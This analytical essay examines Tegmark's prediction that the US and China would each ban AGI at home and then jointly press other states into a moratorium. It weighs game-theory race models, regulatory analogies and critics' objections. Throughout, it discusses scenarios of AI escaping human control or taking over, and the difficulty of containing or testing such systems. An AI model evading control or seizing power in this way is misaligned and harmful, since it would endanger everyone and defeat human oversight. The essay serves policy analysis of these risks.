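# Would the United States and China each adopt national AI safety standards and then agree on an international AGI moratorium?

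## What exactly is predicted, and by whom?

In November 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark predicted that the United States and China would each stop their own companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and would then press every other country to sign a treaty against building it. AGI is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. He made the prediction at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, after the moderator asked him how America should respond to AI's rapid development, given China.

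According to Web Summit's own account, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, Tegmark expected the two governments to begin separately, with national safety standards like the ones they already apply to medicines and aeroplanes. They would talk to each other only afterwards, about how to make sure that North Korea, or some other country, does not build AGI. Together they would then press all other countries to join a moratorium, a treaty under which nobody builds AGI "until the control problem has been solved". His reasoning was that both governments like their power, and neither would let a company build something that might take it away.

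### The terms

Tegmark (2024) defines his terms most fully in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from the month before Lisbon. He adopts the definition of AGI given above, from the AI researcher Shane Legg. His wording elsewhere is looser. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he described AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human and said that nobody had it yet.

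Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in essentially every field. Tegmark expects it to follow AGI quickly, because an AI better at making AI than a company's staff could design its successor, which could design the next one.

The control problem, which remains unsolved, is how to keep humans reliably in control of AI that is more capable than they are. Traditionally, some researchers have looked for ways to constrain such a system directly, for instance by formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified). Others have tried to "align" it, so that its goals match humanity's interests and keep matching them as it improves itself. Tegmark thinks AGI will probably arrive before either approach works. He also complains that much of what companies call alignment only trains a chatbot not to say harmful things.

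He wants what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps them reach specific goals. Self-driving cars and medical research tools qualify, and so does today's military AI, since commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. AGI is excluded only as long as nobody knows how to control it. Under his scheme, a company that found a way to control its AGI could get it approved and sell it.

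"Superintelligence" now has two meanings, sometimes within the same news story. The White House said in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The phrase, or "SI" for short, now covers all AI, including chatbots. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from November 2026, reports that Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, by which he means AI in general. The same story quotes "Superintelligence is Arriving", an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, about machines a thousand times smarter than people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* specifies which sense Wang intended. The "super intelligence" dialogue that Stan (2026) describes in *US and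 China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* is therefore a dialogue about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that either government has taken up Tegmark's particular worry.

### The strategy Tegmark wrote against

*The Hopium Wars* is mostly an attack on a rival plan, the "entente" proposed by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the passage that Tegmark quotes, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales AI up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition uses its AI to achieve military superiority and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. More and more states join, until the last adversaries are better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered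 other countries civilian nuclear technology. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Tegmark objects that China would race too, both sides would cut corners on safety, and whoever finished first would lose control of the result. He therefore calls it a "suicide race".

Despite the polemic, both plans end with a powerful bloc getting the remaining states to stop competing. They differ on whether China belongs to the bloc or is its main target, and on whether the bloc should hurry towards AGI. Amodei has since changed his position on speed, and by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". His plan still involves a contest with China, however. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes him as wanting to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as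 large as possible", to give them room to pace. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance.

Tegmark instead proposes that every country develop tool AI at full speed, provided it meets national safety standards, and hold back AGI like a drug that regulators have not yet approved. He argues that countries adopted standards for drugs and aircraft for their own benefit and can be expected to do the same for AI. Regulators then found it useful to compare notes with foreign counterparts and harmonise rules, which made exporting easier. AI regulation would follow the same course, until the United States and China had an incentive for "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit".

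That is close to the Lisbon prediction, but not identical. The concern in the essay is that AI companies will dodge the standards by moving to places with weak or corrupt governments, while in Lisbon it was North Korea. Pressuring a hostile state that wants AGI for itself is much harder than pressuring a small government that hosts a foreign company, which is fairly ordinary diplomacy. The outcomes also differ, since other countries adopt the standards in the essay but sign a moratorium in the Lisbon prediction.

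Tegmark gave two more interviews around the time of the conference. In *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, Davies's interview for Euronews, he said he hoped for worldwide safety standards, with Washington and Beijing each pushing their allies to join. His CNBC interview, which Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) reprints, is closer to what he said in Lisbon and includes both North Korea and the moratorium. He added that China would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

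### Why the order is unusual

People who want a ban on very powerful AI usually start with a treaty. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, presents an international prohibition as the only solution. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls for Trump and Xi to sign one directly. Such proposals rest on reasoning familiar from arms control. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If she is right, neither government will restrict its own companies while its rival's are unrestricted, so a national standard strict enough to stop AGI would have to wait for a deal.

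Tegmark reverses this order. In his sequence, restraint at home does not depend on a bargain, because each government is protecting itself from its own companies. He told Euronews this vision was "much simpler", and it would be, because the first steps would not require trust between the two rivals or verification (checking that the other parties to an agreement comply). Both would be needed later, since the question about North Korea is how to be sure of compliance.

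The earlier steps of the prediction assume that the wish to stay in power is enough to stop Washington and Beijing from building AGI, but the later steps depend on doubting that. If that wish is enough, it should also stop Pyongyang, and a treaty would add little. The treaty matters only if some governments misjudge the danger, believe they can control what they build, or cannot police their own territory. But a government in Washington or Beijing could make the same mistakes.

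### The five links

The prediction contains five separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

| Link | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The United States adopts a standard that stops AGI | A binding federal rule that forbids building AGI until the developer can show that it stays under control | A government programme to build AGI; rules that are voluntary or require only disclosure |
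| 2. China adopts one too | A binding Chinese rule with the same effect, which the state enforces against its own companies | State support for AGI, combined with limits on what it may say or do inside China |
| 3. The two coordinate | Joint work on AGI itself once both standards exist, such as common tests or harmonised rules | Talks that never get beyond incidents, trade or military use |
| 4. They press other states together | A shared policy that ties chips, trade or aid to a country's promise not to build AGI | Either power shielding a partner, or rejecting international rules on AI outright |
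| 5. A moratorium lasts until control is solved | A treaty in force that bans AGI and names control as the condition for lifting the ban | A statement of principles without a ban; a ban that expires on a fixed date; AGI arriving first |

A standard that governed only the sale of AI would not satisfy the first link, since a company could still build AGI and use it internally. Tegmark says that standards for the riskiest technologies must cover development, and he puts potentially uncontrollable AGI in the same class as bioengineering that could cause a pandemic. On 20 November 2024, soon after Lisbon, Tegmark (2024) attacked a recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that reports to Congress, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. Funding such a programme would refute the first link, but the recommendation alone does not.

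Strict regulation in China would not by itself confirm the second link either, because China could regulate AI strictly and still pursue AGI. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she expects Beijing to try to dominate AGI while limiting what the technology may do domestically.

Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but the only detail American officials gave concerned human involvement in military decisions. That same month, according to VOA, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. As long as this remains American policy, it counts against links 4 and 5.

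Tegmark also predicts the order of events, and he could be wrong about that even if everything else came true. This would happen if the two presidents signed a moratorium treaty first and their countries then passed domestic laws to carry it out.

### Forecast or recommendation?

Tegmark says both that this will happen and that it should, and he does not always distinguish the two claims. In Lisbon he introduced the sequence with "I think what will happen is", but he called it "my optimistic path forward" to CNBC and a "vision for success" to Euronews. In the essay, he advocates national standards and considers it likely that international coordination will follow. The two claims need different evidence. If Congress never passes a standard, the forecast will be wrong, but that won't show that the recommendation was wrong, just as evidence that a moratorium is likely wouldn't show that it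 is a good idea.

Tegmark restated the forecast in late 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who helped to write America's AI Action Plan. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he says there is "no way" China will allow a race to superintelligence while nobody knows how to control it. He expected the United States to follow, as its national security officials came to see superintelligence as a threat. This is as confident as anything he said in Lisbon, but his 2024 forecast was about AGI rather than superintelligence. The change makes the forecast easier to fulfil, because a country could permit AGI and still forbid superintelligence. By his own reasoning, it also makes the predicted restraint less protective, because he expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

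The condition for lifting the ban has also become stricter. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira reads out the statement under debate, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is also "strong public buy-in". The Lisbon moratorium would end when somebody solved the control problem, whereas this one could continue after that if the public didn't support lifting it. Ball doubted that governments could agree on such a ban. He also thought it would be hard to end, because researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, and the few licensed by governments to try would hold a monopoly.

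In 2026 Tegmark's language became more conditional. Before that year's May summit between Trump and Xi, he spoke at a panel held by Senator Bernie Sanders (recorded as *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*). He said that both governments share an incentive not to build superintelligence and "for no one else in the world to do it either", which keeps the core of the North Korea step. But he made this conditional on national security circles in both countries coming to understand the danger, and he described the future as a choice between two paths. In July he told Democracy Now! that it is "a mistake to ask what will happen", because people should ask what they want to happen. He doesn't withdraw the prediction in these statements, but he now sounds more like an advocate than a forecaster.

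He also did not give a date or a probability for the sequence in any of these statements. He came closest in the debate with Ball, where he said that people would probably have to choose between the two futures "within the next year or two", which means by about the end of 2027. The prediction also implies a deadline, since a moratorium on AGI has to be in place before anyone builds AGI. In July 2026 he said that most leaders of the AI companies expected to build AGI within two years, and that some thought it would take five.

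## Would self-interest alone lead each government to stop AGI at home?

Tegmark's case for the first two links depends on a distinction between an arms race and what he calls a suicide race. He writes in *The Hopium Wars* that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a suicide race lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects AGI to arrive before anybody can control it, so neither Washington nor the Communist Party has anything to gain from letting a company build it. When readers of the essay asked about cooperation with China, he answered that each country would abstain "unilaterally".

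If loss of control is certain, the argument from self-interest is hard to fault, because building AGI guarantees disaster while abstaining leads to it only if the rival builds. But by Tegmark's definition both sides lose if *either* finishes, so a government that abstains protects itself only from its own companies. One reader objected to the line Tegmark quotes from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", and wrote that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different.

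Another reader argued that if AGI were not certain to escape control, some leaders would take the risk to keep the other side from taking over. Either country could also set safety standards for consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for military purposes. The reader thought Tegmark's argument could still work in two cases. In the first, both sides trust each other to apply their standards everywhere, which requires international cooperation. In the second, everybody knows that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable, so the proposal depends on winning the old argument about how dangerous AGI is.

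A third reader said the answer depends on how likely AGI is to take over, how bad it would be for the United States if China got controllable AGI first, and how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. If the US government is confident that China will go ahead regardless, racing could be its best option even when AGI is likely to take over.

### A simple model

These quantities fit into a small model of one government deciding whether to build AGI:

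- *p* is the chance that whoever builds AGI loses control of it.
- *q* is the chance that the rival builds it if this government abstains.
- *W* is the gain from having AGI under control.
- *L* is the loss if the rival has AGI under control.
- *D* is the loss if control fails, whoever built the system.

Count a world without AGI as zero, and assume for now that a government which races gets there first. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Abstaining is worth −*q*[(1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*], since nothing happens unless the rival builds, and if it does the outcome is either defeat or disaster. Racing is better when

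(1 − *p*)(*W* + *qL*) > *p*(1 − *q*)*D*,

which, solved for *p*, gives

*p* < (*W* + *qL*) / (*W* + *qL* + (1 − *q*)*D*).

The numerator is the government's gain from winning the race plus the defeat it might otherwise have suffered. The denominator adds the disaster, multiplied by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival would have run the same risk anyway. A government looking only at its own interests does not count that share of the danger against racing, because it would have faced it even if it had stopped.

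The table gives the highest *p* at which racing is still worthwhile, with *W* = *L* = 1. All the numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance that the rival builds (*q*) | *D* = 10 | *D* = 50 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the disaster is ten times as bad as defeat, a government that is sure its rival will abstain should race only if the risk is below 9%. If it thinks the rival is 90% likely to build, it should race at any risk up to 66%. A worse disaster makes governments more cautious in every row except the bottom one, where the rival is certain to build and the size of the disaster makes no difference.

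Self-interest is therefore enough only if leaders think that *p* is high or *q* is low. Surveys of AI researchers give estimates of *p* that could support either choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts median forecasts of human extinction at around 5%. It also cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to comparably bad outcomes, and an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Its own model uses 15%. With *D* = 10, a government that puts *p* at 5% should race even if its rival is certain to abstain. At 15%, it should abstain only if it thinks the rival is less than 28% likely to build, and at 31%, only if it thinks the rival is less than 64% likely to. Tegmark gives no number in the essay, but he considers it "overwhelmingly likely" that rapid scaling will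 produce AGI before anyone can control it. If *p* is 90%, a government should abstain unless it is about 98% sure that the rival will build, so his conclusion, or something close to it, follows from his estimate of the risk.

Lowering *q* requires information about the rival, and a published safety standard provides little. US officials could read a Chinese law banning AGI and still wonder what the Chinese army was doing. The motive Tegmark relies on also gives a government more reason to stop companies than to stop its own work, since a ruler who fears that a private firm will build something more powerful than the state might take over the project instead of ending it.

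Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example that poses a problem for the argument that governments would stop AGI because they love power. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and regards falling under China's power as being as bad as losing control to a machine. A state that cares only about its survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. In the model above, *W* = 0 and *L* = *D*, so the formula reduces to *p* < *q*. So even a government that wants only to keep the power it has would race whenever it thought a rival was more likely to build superintelligence than it was to lose control of its own.

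### Have leaders misread the payoffs?

Tegmark replied to his critics that American and Chinese leaders "still haven't fully understood the game theory payout matrix". He said a well-funded disinformation campaign, like those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, had persuaded people that companies would work out how to control AGI in time. In the model's terms, he was claiming that the true *p* is close to 1 and that leaders think it is much lower. He told one reader that he had yet to hear a version of the "but China!" argument that made sense to anybody who accepted that building AGI was a suicide race.

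That is partly fair, but many people who take the danger seriously don't accept it. Tegmark himself says that Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to build AGI first, agree that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but both men predict that they won't lose control. A sympathetic reader thought they "may very well be right" and expected that hope of control would drive many of the people involved, whether or not it was justified. If *p* is 0.2 and China is likely enough to build AGI, the "but China!" argument makes sense.

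Another reader suggested that supporters of the entente fear permanent authoritarianism more than losing control. Tegmark replied that it would still be crazy for them, or for China, to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that both countries would do better to keep building powerful tools they can control and to stay within today's mutual nuclear deterrence, where neither has an incentive to try to conquer the other. Someone else pointed out that a builder can run a permanent dictatorship with AGI only by keeping control of it, so a person who thinks control is unlikely should worry less about the dictatorship. In the model, too, *L* counts only with probability 1 − *p*.

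The reply also changes Tegmark's prediction. If leaders currently have the payoffs wrong, their self-interest will produce national bans only after they change their minds. More alarm might not produce those bans, either. One reader described officials who would want a dangerous system in a laboratory to find out how dangerous it was before deciding what treaties to seek. The more danger these officials saw, the more they would spend on building the system, unless they believed it could escape from the laboratory.

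### Which game is it?

Much of the published work asks whether the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers not to race unless it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman argue for the second. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does best by doing what the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 89% likely to race. The 10 is an assumption, but they say the analysis would hold with a much milder preference for restraint.

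One argument that states prefer restraint is that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A decisive advantage would probably also require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country, so a project meant to defend American democracy could end it. That last danger makes winning less valuable to a democracy, but it might make winning more valuable to a ruling party that already wants a monopoly of power.

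Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that racing is in nobody's self-interest. They doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and they argue that cooperation, perhaps with some careful deterrence, would limit the danger from a rival at much lower risk. If they are right, *W* and *L* are both smaller than they look. Cutting each to a fifth has the same effect in the table as raising *D* from 10 to 50, so at *q* = 0.9 racing is the better choice only if the risk is below 28%.

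If each government wins half the time when both race, the numbers in the first column make the simple model a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 0.09 and a trust dilemma when it is above. People who disagree about which game this is therefore partly disagree about how dangerous AGI is. A RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon similarly found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

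A trust dilemma is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't support the order of events that Tegmark predicts, because restraint still depends on confidence in the rival, as Wagman argued. Katzke and Futerman want a system for verifying an international agreement because they think no realistic promise could reassure a state whose survival was at stake. On their account, some of the work that Tegmark leaves for the third link has to be done before the two governments stop AGI at home.

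### When would a government stop alone?

Roussel and colleagues come closest to testing his stronger claim, that each government would stop regardless of what the other did. Two of them work with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing carries no such risk. The chance of winning also depends on who is ahead and how uncertain the technology is. They count a safe win as 1 and call the loss from a catastrophe *C*.

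They find four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause, each for its own reasons. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is ahead and fears catastrophe, while the laggard sees an opportunity and races.

By their formulas, two equally capable states race if *C* is below about 1.6, assuming that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is at the lower of the two plotted levels. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless of what the other does. (The first column of the table, converted to the formulas' units, corresponds to a *C* of 4.5, in the middle of the Trust range.) Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be as sure that a sprint would succeed. If one state has a lead big enough to win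 88% of the time when both behave alike, Subversion covers values of *C* from about 1.4 to 3.6. That would be bad for the national-first sequence, because the leading country would adopt a standard and the other would use the opportunity to catch up.

The model reaches Safe Harmony, the outcome Tegmark describes, with a definition of "pause" that doesn't require giving up on superintelligence. A state that pauses develops it with maximum safety and can still win. In the case of equal states above, it beats a racing rival about 18% of the time, and this chance makes a lone pause worthwhile. If the uncertainty is halved, the careful state almost never wins, and the threshold rises from 8.9 to about 53. Under a moratorium that forbids building AGI at all, the chance would be zero, and no value of *C* would be high enough to justify pausing alone.

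A lone pause can also make sense even if the cautious side loses. The simple model assumes that *p*, the risk of disaster, stays the same whether one country builds or two compete. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the founding paper of this literature, argues that competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. Suppose that a lone builder would run a 20% risk and that *W* = *L* = 1 and *D* = 10, as before. A government facing an equally capable rival that is certain to build should still stay out if its own entry would push the risk above 28%. Staying out would mean accepting an 80% chance of defeat to make a disaster somewhat less likely. The arithmetic supports Tegmark here, but it is difficult to imagine a president or a general secretary defending that choice to colleagues.

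### If the rival will build it anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Tegmark. He models two states that are already racing and asks when one of them would deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays for the investment and gets nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, while the second gets almost nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. Because the expected loss from ruin is the same whether a state leads or follows, it doesn't affect the state's choice. The state deploys once the prize, multiplied by the chance that the system is safe, exceeds the investment, however terrible the ruin would be.

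Tan calls the result a "suicide region", where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because letting its rival go first would be worse. A greater catastrophe makes the region wider. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that waits survives as long as the other side fears retaliation. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes.

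This is the bottom row of the table, where *q* = 1. Tan compares deploying first with having the rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that neither does. He defends this by saying that the RAND study describes the choice before a race begins, while in his model the rival is already accelerating by default. But at *q* = 0.9 the size of the disaster matters a good deal, since raising *D* from 10 to 100 lowers the highest risk at which racing is still in a government's interest from 66% to 16%. His result is a warning about what happens when governments become certain of each other's intentions, but it doesn't show that they must become certain. Some people are already close to certain about China's. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence by citing the chief executive of Alibaba, who had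 just announced a path towards it with more than $53 billion of investment.

Tan accepts that a government with reliable proof that its rival was years away from AGI could go back to weighing the risks on their merits. When AGI is close, he expects information to have the opposite effect, because a laggard that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. It therefore helps to know that a rival has no AGI programme, but knowing exactly how close an existing programme is to AGI may be dangerous.

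He is also sceptical that a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, would stop the race, because the advantage of winning would remain. Such a disaster could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than the other's. In the simple model with *D* = 10, a government that puts the risk at 20% whoever builds AGI will race once it thinks the rival is more than 43% likely to build it. If it puts its own risk at 20% and the rival's at 50%, that threshold falls to 22%. Fear of AGI then becomes a reason to build it first, so Tegmark's campaign to make leaders more afraid would have to persuade them that their own laboratories are no safer than anybody else's.

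Tan proposes changing the payoffs rather than relying on restraint. Developers would post a deposit and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, and a treaty would oblige the winner to share the proceeds. In his model, an equal split removes the advantage of being first, but two rivals could hardly arrange one by acting separately.

His assumption that racing guarantees the prize also makes racing look better than it probably is. If each government had an even chance of winning when both raced, the thresholds in the first column of the table would fall from 0.23 to 0.17 at *q* = 0.5, and from 0.66 to 0.50 at *q* = 0.9. The top and bottom rows would not change.

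### Do governments behave like this?

All these models assume players who weigh probabilities sensibly, but the little experimental evidence suggests that competition also affects people in other ways. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money at once, but built up a risk that reached at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind could lead to unsafe choices, as could a person's willingness to take risks. The participants weren't heads of government, and their unsafe choices put only themselves at risk. In an AGI race, the reckless side would share the damage with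 everybody, which ought to make caution even harder.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about what governments believe. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and almost none of it bears on what leaders in Beijing think. Founding an institute to test AI is also a much smaller step than forbidding a company to build its most valuable product.

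They also concede that countries are not single players. An American president has to think about the next election, and short-term political interests may conflict with the country's long-term interests. Tegmark's argument has the same problem, because the US government would lose its power to an uncontrolled AGI only at some uncertain date, while the officials who would have to stop it may suffer politically right away.

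## What would a national standard have to require?

To stop AGI, a government would need a rule that its officials could apply to a particular company and system. In *The Hopium Wars* and in his debate with Ball, Tegmark models his rule on those for industries that already need permission to expose the public to danger. He wants an AI regulator that works like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States.

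### The product-safety model

Under this model a company needs a regulator's approval before it releases a product, and the burden is on the company to prove that the product is safe. Tegmark's example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused limb defects in babies. A rule against medicines that cause limb defects would not stop a drug that damages the kidneys. Regulators therefore ask for a clinical trial that measures all the side effects and benefits, and independent experts weigh them against each other.

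He told Ball that a law on AI wouldn't have to define superintelligence either. It would list outcomes that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government. Developers would then have to convince the experts that their systems wouldn't cause any of these outcomes.

The requirements would get stricter as the possible harm increased. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Tegmark proposes four classes of AI, modelled on how regulators treat cough medicine and fentanyl differently. A translation program, whose worst mistake would probably be embarrassing, would face very easy requirements. A system that excels at designing proteins or DNA would get more scrutiny, and the developer of a very powerful system would have to show that it can keep the system under control. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft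 and engines, similarly tells engine makers in its guidance to reduce the likelihood of a failure in proportion to the severity of its effects.

### The limits for engines and reactors

Tegmark also wants numerical safety limits. In the essay he gives the limits as one failure in a million per hour for jet engines and a one-in-a-million risk of meltdown per year for nuclear reactors. A year later he told Ball that the reactor limit was one in 10,000 years, and that a company must meet it before it starts building. American regulators use somewhat different figures.

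| Event | Tegmark's figure | Regulator's figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous engine failure, such as an uncontrolled fire | 1 in 1 million per hour, for any failure | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Requirement |
| Major engine failure | The same | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Requirement |
| Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 1 million per year (2024); 1 in 10,000 per year (2025) | 1 in 10,000 per year | Goal |
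| Large release of radioactive material | None | 1 in 1 million per year | Proposed guideline |

The engine limits come from the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007). Tegmark's figure lies within the range for major failures, but it is at least ten times too lax for hazardous ones. The rule sets no rate for an engine that only loses power. Tegmark is right that manufacturers have to predict a failure rate, but the FAA concedes that "absolute proof is not possible" at such low probabilities. It accepts engineering judgement and previous experience, combined with sound design and testing. When nobody can sensibly estimate a part's failure rate, the manufacturer can rely on separate rules about the part's integrity.

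For reactors, his later figure is the better one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a goal of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC proposed one in a million as a guideline for large radioactive releases. Under NRC policy, both figures are goals to use in writing regulations, and a company does not have to meet either one to get a licence.

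The NRC brochure *New Reactors* describes the probabilistic risk assessment that each reactor applicant must complete, which estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. Under a new licensing rule, applicants must also demonstrate safety with risk measures that the NRC accepts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

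A government can license a dangerous technology before it can measure the risk. Nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of ordinary nuclear reactors until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, but regulators had been approving them for years by then. They made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents, required several layers of protection, and relied on containment and distance to protect the public if an accident happened anyway. For AGI, though, experts disagree about whether any containment would hold, and there is no previous experience to inform engineering judgement.

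A numerical standard for AGI would also need a unit. Engines and reactors have failure rates per hour or per year, while a loss of control over AGI might happen only once. One of Tegmark's readers said he might support requiring developers to estimate their AI's chance of ending the world at less than 1%, a limit 10,000 times as high as one in a million. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at 0.01% over ten years without further regulation, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Even that is about one in 100,000 per year, ten times the reactor limit in Tegmark's essay.

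### Development and the state's own projects

The FDA approves a drug for sale after the company has made it and tested it on people. Waiting that long is tolerable because a failed trial harms only the participants. If AGI escaped during testing, it could harm everybody, so the regulator would have to step in before anybody built it.

Tegmark isn't consistent about this. A rule based on his comparison with unapproved drugs would pause only the "deployment" of AGI, and the lightest rule he offered Ball would apply only before launch. But he also told Ball that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled, and some of his other comparisons fit that position better. In Shapira's transcript he points out that he can't start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be. Biologists need special facilities and advance approval for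 gain-of-function research, which means making a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Tegmark regards trying to build self-improving AI as "digital gain-of-function research" and sees no reason to exempt it from binding rules.

A rule on development would still have to let researchers test whether a system is safe. One reader suggested studying a dangerous model in a closed laboratory, slowing it down and injecting noise into it, then gradually relaxing these limits as the tests went well. A second reader thought developers would find this too costly to be realistic. A law could impose the cost on all developers, if the government could find them. The first reader expected better hardware and algorithms to bring self-improving AI within reach of small data centres and then home computers in about ten years. Enforcement would by then involve confiscating personal computers, and he didn't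 believe governments would go that far.

Military programmes are a bigger gap, because the agencies Tegmark uses as models, the FAA and the NRC, regulate civil aircraft and the civilian use of nuclear materials. If Congress copied either agency for AI, the Pentagon could go on building AGI. Tegmark trusts commanders to keep military AI under control because they want that control, but he wouldn't accept the same argument from a company.

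A government may also want to take risks that its regulator could not approve. In the simple model of the race, a government can gain by racing even at a risk of several per cent. A regulator with a limit of one in a million would have to stop a project its own government had reason to want. To do that, the regulator would need legal authority over the military and presidents who respected that authority.

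### Is "tool AI" a usable category?

Several readers objected that Tegmark had assumed what he needed to show. If tool AI is defined as AI that people can control, then "build only tool AI" means "build AI safely". One reader called tool AI a rebrand of what the field already calls safe or aligned AI. He added that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include agents that act independently as long as somebody could control them.

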